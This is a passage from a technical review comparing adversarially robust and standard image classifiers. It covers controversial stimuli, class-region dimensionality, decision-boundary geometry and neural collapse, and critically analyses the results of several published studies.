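This search adjusts 130 numbers, while a 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 pixel values. It also needs no gradients, so a network cannot appear robust merely because its gradients are unusable. All the pictures contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous. The generator makes it harder to produce a disagreement from meaningless patterns, but the search cannot find disagreements over images that the generator cannot produce.

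### People often side with the robust network

Golan and colleagues compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, including three standard and two robust networks. They selected two batches of controversial images, each with 20 images for every one of the 21 pairs of networks. Sixty people each rated one batch and 60 ordinary test images, judging how likely each of the ten classes was to be present. The table shows how well the networks' outputs correlated with these ratings.

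| Network | Training | Clean error | Correlation with people, controversial images | Correlation with people, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | standard | 4.4% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Wide ResNet | standard | 6.2% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Predictive coding network | standard | 6.7% | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 13.0% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 18.4% | 0.34 | 0.62 |

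The robust networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard networks did on the controversial images, but worse on ordinary ones. The correlations for controversial images combine all 21 pairs, so they do not measure how often people chose a robust network's label over a standard network's. Reznik and colleagues report that when a robust network was paired with a standard one, people tended to agree with the robust network.

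This tendency may have the same cause as the uneven transfer of attacks. A robust network becomes confident in a class only when the image changes substantially, while a faint pattern can be enough for a standard network. The search can therefore produce an image in which the robust network detects the visible shape of a horse and the standard network detects a "cat" pattern too faint for people to notice. People see only the horse, so they agree with the robust network. If this explanation is right, the result shows that the robust network ignores patterns people cannot see, but not that it places the boundary between cats and horses where people do.

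The advantage also depends on the kind of adversarial training. On controversial images of handwritten digits, a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget had a correlation of 0.57 with people, compared with 0.43 to 0.50 for four standard networks. A network trained with an ℓ∞ budget reached only 0.46. Other training methods can also improve the match with people. A CIFAR-10 network trained to model both the images and their labels had a correlation of 0.35 on controversial images and 0.83 on ordinary ones.

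The instructions may have affected the ratings too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers told participants that every image contained hints of at least one class, and offered them a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. Some of the agreement may therefore come from faint shapes that people would not normally report as a cat or a horse.

### Robust networks against each other

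Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks also agree with people on images built to make two robust networks disagree. They used four ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L, a ViT-B and a Swin-L, all trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each of the six pairs of networks, they produced three images for every ordered pair of eight classes, 1,008 images in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, giving ten judgments per image. They chose between the two target classes and reported how certain they were.

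On images built to make two networks disagree, each classifier predicted people's choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images do not explain the difference, because the networks matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even when all ten participants agreed.

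However, the way the images were selected makes low scores inevitable. The two target networks give opposite answers to every image, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. Their scores therefore add up to 100%, and since all four networks appear in equally many images, the average across all four is 50%. Two networks that matched people on 95% of ordinary photographs would also average 50% on images selected because the two networks disagree on them.

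The even split between the networks is more informative. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's predictions, with as much variation as real people show. These simulated choices matched that network 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, although the images still targeted it. In the real experiment, within each pair of networks, people's choices matched either one 42.1% to 57.9% of the time. No pair differed significantly from an even split, so none of the four networks was reliably closer to people than the others.

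The fixed average does not apply to networks that the search did not target. Each of the four networks, when tested on images made for the other three, matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen further robust networks from RobustBench averaged 67.3%, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Their clean and robust accuracies were not significantly related to how well they matched people.

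The 14-point gap between the seventeen networks and the participants is better evidence than the scores near 50% that the networks generally differ from people. The gap may still exaggerate the difference on photographs, because the search selected images on which robust networks disagree, and other robust networks may share some of the same weaknesses.

All 21 classifiers were robust, so the results cannot show whether people would prefer a robust network's answer to a standard network's on the same kind of image. Repeating the experiment with one robust and one standard network in each pair would test this. The two scores would still add up to 100%, but they could be far from equal. The generator would also make it harder for the search to get the required answer from the standard network with an invisible pattern, as it may have done in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

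### Objects that lose their texture

A direct comparison of a robust and a standard network inside an image generator does exist, though without human participants. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text by gradually removing noise. Their method searches for an image x that maximises

p_robust(y | x) − p_standard(y | x)

where y is one chosen class. This asks for less than a controversial stimulus does. The robust network has to assign a high probability to class y, but the standard network only has to assign it a low one and need not be confident about any other class.

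The search starts with random noise and the text "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. Augustin and colleagues made every later step deterministic, so the final picture depends only on the starting noise and the text inputs. They could then calculate how a small change in these inputs would affect the difference between the two probabilities, and adjust the inputs to increase that difference.

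They applied this to two small vision transformers (ViT-S), one robust and one standard. Both usually labelled the starting picture correctly with high confidence. During the search, the objects kept their shapes but lost most of their texture, leaving their surfaces smooth and cartoon-like. People would still assign them to the same class. The robust network's confidence rose, while the standard network's fell to zero.

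Augustin and colleagues interpret this as a *shape bias*, meaning that the robust network relies more on an object's outline and less on its surface. The standard network's failure on these pictures shows that it depends on something the smooth objects lack. The pictures are weaker evidence that the robust network relies on shape, since it could be using colour or the arrangement of large patches. An image that combines the shape of one class with the texture of another is a more direct test, because the two cues favour different labels.

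Awad and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different method, integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a network's output by adding up gradients as the image brightens from black. In a picture of an ostrich, the important pixels for a robust DenseNet-121 were on the head, body and legs, while those for the standard version were spread over the feathers and patches of background. This is one example, but it fits the smooth objects from Stable Diffusion and the frogs on plain backgrounds that Seguin and colleagues described.

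A preference for shape does not make robust networks better on every image with little visible texture. Heavy fog hides fine detail, but in the test by Croce and colleagues it harmed the three robust networks much more than the standard one. Fog also lowers the contrast of outlines, while the smooth objects' outlines keep their contrast. A test would have to vary texture and contrast separately to show which affects each network.

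### From built images to photographs

How often two networks disagree on images built to make them disagree doesn't show how often they disagree on photographs. The accuracies of Fenaux and colleagues' standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks imply that they disagreed, on average, on at least 6.3% of images before any attack and at least 82.7% of the AutoAttack images generated from standard source networks.

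Results on controversial images, which are built to make networks disagree, may not hold for photographs. In Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the networks that matched people better on controversial images matched them less well on ordinary ones. Both results are consistent with the robust networks ignoring faint patterns. Such a pattern can favour a class that nobody sees in a controversial image, but in a photograph it usually favours the correct class, so a network that uses it makes fewer errors and agrees with people more often.

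Generated images are most useful for studying ordinary photographs when they suggest an error that researchers can look for in real ones. When Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP with a standard ImageNet classifier, they generated pictures of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge". They then found real pictures that CLIP mislabelled in the same way in LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. Researchers could test the robust and standard transformers similarly, using real pictures of smooth objects such as plastic toys and ceramic figures. They could measure how often only the robust network labels these pictures correctly, and compare that with the rate for textured objects of the same classes.

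## The region of image space each network assigns to a class

A search for a controversial stimulus produces one image. Salvatore and colleagues ran a simpler search up to a million times for each class and network, and measured how widely the resulting images were scattered. They argue that standard networks assign an enormous range of images to each class, which makes them easy to attack, and that more robust networks assign a narrower range.

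A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Almost every point in this cube looks like television static, but a classifier still gives each one a label. A small change to such an image is often enough to make a standard network confident in its label.

### Sampling a class

The *perceptual manifold* of a class c is the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above a threshold, here 0.9:

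PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

The images a network assigns to a class form a set in image space, which has D dimensions, one for each pixel value. This set is distinct from the clusters that classes form in the network's activations. Nobody can list every image in the set, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it as follows.

1. Draw all 3,072 pixel values at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of log p(c | x) with respect to the pixels, and take a step in that direction.
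3. Move any value outside the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep the image.

The search is close to a PGD attack without a perturbation budget. For some robust networks, it succeeded only with momentum or added noise. It failed altogether for dogs in one robust network and for horses in WideResNet-94-16, the RobustBench leader.

The shared threshold excludes more real photographs from a robust network's regions than from a standard network's. On CIFAR-10 photographs that they label correctly, standard networks often have a confidence of at least 95%, while robust networks typically have 60–70%. A typical cat photograph therefore lies inside a standard network's cat region but outside a robust network's, which contains only images that the network labels "cat" more confidently than it does most photographs of cats.

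### Two ways to count dimensions

The *participation ratio* measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction, then

d_PR = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Samples that vary equally in three directions have a participation ratio of 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. A direction with almost no variance adds almost nothing to the ratio, which makes it more stable than a count of all directions with nonzero variance.

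The participation ratio counts straight directions. Points spread around a circle have a ratio of 2, although one coordinate is enough to locate each point. The number of coordinates needed is called the intrinsic dimension, and the *two-nearest-neighbour* method estimates it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between a sample and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) derived the method in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*.

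If the samples are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. A ball whose radius is smaller by a factor μ has only μ^(−d) of the volume, so

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

In two dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the nearest for 83% of samples. In 20 dimensions this is true for 15% of samples, and in 500 dimensions for practically none. The method finds the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios of these distances. For 2,500 points on a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01.

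The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension d, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. Salvatore and colleagues treat their estimates for the networks as lower bounds because the estimates were still rising at a million samples.

### What the measurements show

| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
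| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Samples from a standard WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

Across 18 networks from RobustBench, both measures fell as robust accuracy rose. Only one of the 18 had standard training, so the trend mostly reflects differences among robust networks.

The participation ratio varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the ratio was 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore withstand many attacks even though its samples for some classes are spread almost as widely as a standard network's. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and some of the samples were recognisable animals. Another robust network produced recognisable dogs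 and horses with ratios of about 300. Almost all other samples looked like noise.

The noise also changes with robustness. Samples from the standard network have about equal power at every spatial frequency, like white noise. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so coarse patterns dominate. The spectra of samples from robust networks lie between the two, but the directions in which these samples vary most overlap with those of photographs only slightly more than chance would predict.

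On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8, used nine classes and considered only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy. The participation ratio for a standard ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. Among the robust networks, the ratio again fell as robust accuracy rose.

### From dimension to distance

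Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with vulnerability through a simplified model. The class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point of the cube, and x is another random point. The expected squared distance between them is

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. A random value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two such values has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid can match x in its own d directions if it is long enough, but each of the other D − d directions adds 1/6. The second term applies when the ellipsoid is too short to reach.

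The simulation drew the half-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R, so its second term is worth comparing with the distance to the ellipsoid.

| d | First term | Second term, from the formula | Second term, for the ellipsoid itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 508.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 470.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.9 | about 51 |

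Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional region, which fits the ellipsoid but not their formula. A sphere approximates the ellipsoid poorly because it has no short axes. The conclusion that distance falls sharply at high dimension holds either way.

In this model, the first term implies that the most robust networks already have nearly all the protection that low dimension can give. Two random points in the cube have an expected squared distance of 512. A region with 250 dimensions is already at 92% of that value, and reducing it to 20 dimensions would add only another 7 or 8 percentage points. The model therefore cannot explain why attacks still lower the RobustBench leader's accuracy by 20 percentage points, or why making its regions as low-dimensional as photographs would help much.

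The model's distances are also much larger than those in real attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared length of at most about 3, while the model's squared distance to a 3,060-dimensional region is about 53. For real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured squared distances from noise that ranged from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The upper figure exceeds the model's maximum of 512, partly because the search stops at a point in the region that is not necessarily the nearest one. The samples also contain many extreme pixel values, which are farther from a random starting point.

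### How much of the dimension comes from the noise

Salvatore and colleagues say their data confirm two predictions, one about dimension and one about distance. Both measurements depend on how far the search moves from its starting noise, so they are not independent. If the search barely moves, the distance is small and the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise.

Suppose the search adds a random mixture of the same 20 patterns to each noise image. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the resulting samples have a participation ratio of about 3,010 if the mixture's average squared length is 3, and about 68 if it is 300. The lower ratio comes entirely from moving farther along the same patterns.

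The standard networks' results are almost exactly what unaltered noise would give. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show how a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio. When every pixel is included, their approximation becomes

1/measured ≈ 1/samples + 1/true

For a million images of pure noise, this gives dimensions of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size. The reported figures for the standard networks are about 3,060 and just over 130,000. Similarly, in a control experiment with CLIP, samples for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters had statistically indistinguishable dimensions.

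Starting the search from photographs would help to distinguish the region's properties from the effects of the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues did this for trucks, using photographs of other classes, and the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely correlated with them. They reported only the distances. The participation ratio for a standard network would probably have been close to that of the original photographs, since the search would hardly have changed them. The same region would then appear to have very few dimensions.

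There is better evidence that standard networks' regions are high-dimensional. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for images that a network assigns to a given class, starting from a photograph of another class and staying within a random flat slice of image space through that photograph. Two flat surfaces normally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, for example, a line normally meets a plane but misses another line. The dimension of the smallest slice in which the search reliably reaches the class is therefore the number of dimensions the region lacks. For a standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions.

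Their trend is the opposite, however. Networks that coped better with random noise and image corruptions had regions with *more* dimensions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies. The results may be compatible, because the earlier study concerns corruptions, not attacks, and uses a threshold of 50%. Repeating the slice method on a standard and a robust network of the same architecture would be a better test of whether adversarial training shrinks a region.

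The two-nearest-neighbour estimates cannot establish the true dimension of the regions. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so an image inside a region can normally change a little in any direction without leaving it. In the strict sense, the regions of both kinds of network could therefore have all 3,072 dimensions. Facco and colleagues show that the estimate for a thin, noisy sheet is 2 with few samples and rises as more samples make its thickness detectable. The lower bounds of 150 and 500 may similarly reflect the regions' thickness at one scale of sampling.

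### From static to photographs

Even a correct measurement of these regions would not show how often the networks disagree on photographs. Two networks could agree on every photograph while labeling every patch of static differently. Salvatore and colleagues compare how widely the regions extend, but not how much one network's cat region overlaps with another's. A simple test of overlap would be to give a standard network's samples to a robust network and count the matching labels, but this would still mostly measure their agreement on noise.

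The idea that high dimension makes networks vulnerable also has an older form, which does not depend on the size of a class region. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell two concentric spheres apart. They proved that, for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

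Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this is about 0.10 on a sphere of radius 1. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it only to 0.14.

The networks trained on the spheres came close to this limit, so the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce their errors. On photographs, a robust network usually makes more errors than a standard one but is harder to attack. The limit on the spheres cannot account for that difference. If photographs have a similar limit, at least the standard network must be far from it, and the explanation has to involve where that network's boundaries lie.

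### Measuring the boundary around a photograph

A network's *decision boundary* is the set of images for which its two highest logits are equal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measures it around real photographs, so the results do not depend on random noise. The paper compares standard and robust versions of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, with the robust versions trained using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It uses 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks labelled correctly.

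An ordinary attack finds one short path to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues looked for 50.

1. Find the shortest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that changes the label and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
2. Find the shortest such perturbation at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Draw 100 random directions from the space that these perturbations span, and search along each for the point where the label changes.

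Step 4 tests whether the boundary is also close between the chosen directions. The search is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so the lengths may overestimate the distance to the boundary.

The published accuracies of the two ResNet-50s imply the counts below. Each count is the number of photographs, out of 100, for which the first or tenth perturbation had to be longer than the stated length.

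| ℓ2 length | First perturbation, standard | First perturbation, robust | Tenth perturbation, standard | Tenth perturbation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

For every photograph, perturbations no longer than 0.5 could change the standard network's label in ten separate directions. For 96 of the photographs, the robust network's tenth perturbation was longer than 0.5. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly with each further direction, by smaller and smaller amounts, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between these too. The wrong labels around a photograph therefore fill a broad area rather than a few isolated points. The training method affected these distances much more than the architecture did.

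Greater distance may seem at odds with the smaller logit gaps that Seguin and colleagues found in robust networks. Distance also depends on how fast the gap closes as the pixels change:

distance ≈ (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖∇(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖

Here zᵢ is the logit of the predicted class, zⱼ is the logit of a competing class, and the denominator is the length of the gradient of zᵢ − zⱼ. Suppose a standard network has a logit gap of 10 and a gradient of length 50, and a robust network has a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 2. The boundary is then 0.2 away for the standard network and 1.0 away for the robust one, even though the robust network is much less confident.

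Adversarial training also kept the decision boundary farther from the images in earlier work. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the boundary during training, mainly on small images of clothing and handwritten digits. In standard training, the boundary moved closer to the images even as accuracy improved, and adversarial training largely prevented this.

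Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther away in some directions than in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, limiting the perturbations to coarse or fine patterns. In the standard network, the boundary was already farther away for fine patterns than for coarse ones, and adversarial training increased the distance for fine patterns the most. Their other experiments indicate that networks form nearby boundaries mainly along features that help predict the label. Together, these results fit the view that adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on fine detail. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, however, the distances were much more even across coarse and fine patterns.

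### Flatter boundaries

The distance formula is exact only if the gap closes at a constant rate, in which case the boundary is flat. *Curvature* measures how sharply a surface bends. It is zero for a flat surface and one divided by the radius for a sphere. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions can bend by a different amount in each of 3,071 perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its principal curvatures.

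The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that robust networks have boundaries with lower average curvature. Paiton and colleagues confirmed this with a new derivation of the curvature formula. They used 50 of the photographs and ten perturbations for each, and replaced the networks' activation functions with smooth ones so that the curvature was well defined.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary most at the points closest to the photographs, and less at points between two photographs of different classes. The two kinds of network also differed less in random directions than in the directions of the shortest perturbations. The change is therefore concentrated where the training attacks were aimed. Flatness makes a robust network's answers near a photograph easier to predict from the network's gradient, but it does not determine which class lies on the other side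 of the boundary.

### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues also recorded the new label that each of the 50 perturbations produced. They summarised the labels for each original class by their entropy, H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of perturbations that led to class j. Entropy is zero if all the perturbations lead to the same class, and highest if they are spread evenly over the other nine.

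| Original class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | WideResNet-70-16, standard | WideResNet-70-16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
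| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |
| Average | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

Of the two ResNet-50s, the robust network had higher entropy for eight of the ten classes. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training surrounds photographs with a greater variety of classes, which are less closely related in meaning to the original photograph. This is compatible with Seguin and colleagues' examples, in which a robust network sometimes matched photographs from different classes.

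The evidence for this effect is not very strong. For the WideResNets, entropy rose for only six classes, and for cats it fell. Each figure comes from ten photographs and one training run. The robust networks' perturbations are also longer, and become visible to a person after about the twentieth, while the standard network's are still hard to see at the fiftieth. Searching farther from a photograph may be enough to find more classes. A fairer comparison would count the classes within the same distance of each photograph, or use only the first few perturbations.

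### How different neighbours lead to different mistakes

If a cat photograph lies closest to "dog" in one network and closest to "deer" in another, the same change to the picture can produce different errors. Suppose the two networks have these leads for "cat":

| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cat logit minus deer logit | 3.0 | 0.5 |

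Both networks label the photograph correctly. Suppose a similar photograph was taken in poor light, which lowers the cat logit by 0.8 in each network and leaves the other logits unchanged. The standard network still labels it "cat", but the robust network labels it "deer". If the light is worse and the cat logit falls by 1.5, the standard network labels it "dog" and the robust network still labels it "deer". This is a shared error in the sense that κ measures, even though the networks give different wrong labels.

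Mickisch and colleagues found that, in both standard and adversarially trained networks, misclassified images were much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. This makes it plausible that many real errors are close enough to the boundary for a small difference between two networks to change the label.

A weakness of this explanation is that ordinary variation, such as poor light or an unusual pose, alters a photograph far more than an attack does, and in a different direction. The class it leads to may not be the one an attacker can reach most easily. The entropies also measure only how varied the neighbouring classes are, not whether a standard and a robust network have different neighbouring classes for the same photograph.

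Paiton and colleagues could not observe such mistakes because they chose photographs that the networks labelled correctly. Their method would work equally well on photographs that a standard and a robust network label differently. One could then check whether the correct class lies just across the mistaken network's nearest boundary, and whether the label it wrongly chose is the nearest other class for similar photographs that it labels correctly.

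## How each network arranges the classes in its last layers

A network's classification layer works on an image's representation, so the label depends on where that representation lies among the classes. In a standard network, long training gathers each class into a tight cluster, and a small perturbation can move an image's representation from one cluster to another. Adversarial training produces wider clusters but makes it harder for a perturbation to move a representation out of its cluster. The wider clusters could explain some of the disagreement between the two networks on unaltered photographs.

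### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described four changes that happen together when standard training continues long after a network has learned to label every training photograph correctly. They called this *neural collapse*. Let h be an image's representation, μ_c the mean of the representations in class c, μ_G the average of all the class means, and m_c = μ_c − μ_G the position of class c's mean relative to μ_G.

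1. The representations of each class gather at their class mean.
2. The vectors m_c become equally long and point as far away from one another as possible.
3. Each class's weights in the classification layer come to point in the same direction as its m_c.
4. The network's label becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The number of classes fixes the angle in the second step. The vectors m_c always add up to zero, so if all C of them have length 1 and meet at the same angle θ, then

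0 = ‖Σ m_c‖² = C + C(C − 1) cos θ, which gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

The angle is 180° for two classes, 120° for three, 96.4° for ten and 90.6° for a hundred. This arrangement is called a *simplex*.

The fourth step follows from the second and third. The squared distance to a class mean is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G)·m_c + ‖m_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if the m_c all have the same length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest (h − μ_G)·m_c. A classification layer with weights proportional to m_c and suitable constants ranks the classes in the same order.

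Researchers track collapse with five numbers, all of which fall to zero when it is complete.

| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Spread within classes | Tr(Σ_B† Σ_W) |
| Angles between class means | Average difference between the cosine of each pair and −1/(C − 1) |
| Lengths of the m_c | Their standard deviation |
| Match between weights and means | Distance between the two sets of vectors, each scaled to length 1 |
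| Nearest-mean rule | Share of images to which the rule and the network give different labels |

Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ_G, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. With ten classes, the means differ in at most nine directions. The first measure includes only the spread in those directions, which are also the only directions that affect which mean is nearest.

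Collapse is far from complete on difficult data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in the original experiments was about 0.0001 on handwritten digits but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. Even when the ratio is small, a cluster can still have internal structure. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), the spread within classes fell by two to three orders of magnitude in standard networks with six hidden layers, and the nearest-mean rule matched the network on more than 99.9% of training images, but a topological measure of variability within each class rose.

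### What an attack does to the clusters

Tight, well-separated clusters might seem hard to attack, and Papyan and colleagues originally suggested that collapse helps robustness. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested this by giving a PreActResNet-18 and a VGG-11 both standard and adversarial training for 400 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with three runs each. The main robust networks were trained against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and reached 100% accuracy on their training photographs, even under attack.

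In the standard networks, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely changed the collapse measures. But under PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255, images of the same class no longer clustered together, and the class averages no longer formed a simplex.

The structure partly reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the label the network gave them. The average of all images wrongly labelled "dog" lay in almost the same direction as the average of ordinary dog images. They call this *cluster leaping*, and compare the small deviations to an angle of 0.2 radians (11.4°), whereas two classes are 96.4° apart.

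They then ran a targeted attack that pushed the images of each class towards the next class on the list. The attacked images again formed clusters at nearly equal angles, in directions close to those of the clean class means. But the clusters were at unequal distances from the centre, and their images remained more scattered than clean ones. An attacked cat therefore gives the classification layer features much like a dog's, as it would in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

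An attacked image shifts toward the wrong class gradually as it passes through the network. Su and colleagues computed the mean activation of each class in each layer and assigned images to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of a standard network, this rule correctly classified about 40% of the attacked images, all of which the full network got wrong. That doesn't make the rule a defence, because the attack targeted only the network's final output.

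In the adversarially trained networks, the class means of clean and attacked training images each formed a simplex, and the angle between the two sets shrank almost to zero. Attacked images were more scattered around their class means than clean ones, and both were more scattered than clean images in a standard network. An attack still moves an image's representation, but usually not far enough to bring it closest to another class. Training with smaller attack budgets gave intermediate results.

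Networks trained with TRADES, the variant that penalises differences between clean and perturbed probabilities, had collapse measures about ten times higher than networks given ordinary adversarial training. Their class means did not approach a simplex, although training had reduced both parts of the loss almost to zero. Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness, and two robust networks can arrange the classes differently.

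Later papers disagree about which arrangement to aim for. *3D-ANC* (2025) pushes class centres towards equal angles to make classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds more robust. *CCAR* (2026) replaces the simplex with separate blocks of dimensions, one for each class, and presents the nearly unused space between blocks as a buffer against perturbations.

Su and colleagues' main results are all for training images, and collapse was weaker on test images, especially in the robust networks. Attacked test images did not form a simplex in either kind of robust network. Researchers also stop training many robust networks well before collapse. The robust teacher that Seguin and colleagues used mislabelled 19.6% of its training photographs, so its classes cannot have collapsed completely. The wider clusters of robust networks are more relevant than the simplex to disagreement on new photographs.

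### How wide the clusters are

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports spread and angles for ResNet-18s after 110 passes, a more typical training length. "Spread" in the table is the squared distance from images to their class mean, relative to the squared distance from that mean to the centre. The angle is between each class's weights and those of the nearest other class, averaged over the classes.

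| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Spread, clean | Spread, attacked | Angle to nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 94.4% | 0.029 | 0.597 | 82.2° |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 83.8% | 0.082 | 0.161 | 73.9° |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.4% | 0.156 | 0.254 | 80.3° |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, with prototypes | 84.6% | 0.059 | 0.084 | 95.3° |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 76.2% | 0.011 | 0.114 | 66.0° |
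| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 57.9% | 0.023 | 0.041 | 69.4° |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.0% | 0.032 | 0.049 | 73.9° |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial, with prototypes | 59.8% | 0.019 | 0.029 | 89.9° |

On clean images, the adversarially trained networks had two to three times the spread of the standard ones. On CIFAR-10, an attack multiplied the standard network's spread by about 20 but only doubled the adversarially trained network's. These comparisons between networks are safer than the absolute values, which are harder to interpret. An attack that moved every image onto another class's mean should give a ratio of about 2.2 for each class, far more than the 0.597 in the table.

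Adversarial training shows no consistent effect on the angles between classes. In the robust network, the nearest rival class is at a smaller angle on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on CIFAR-100. None of the standard networks comes near the simplex angles, which are 96.4° for CIFAR-10 and 90.6° for CIFAR-100.

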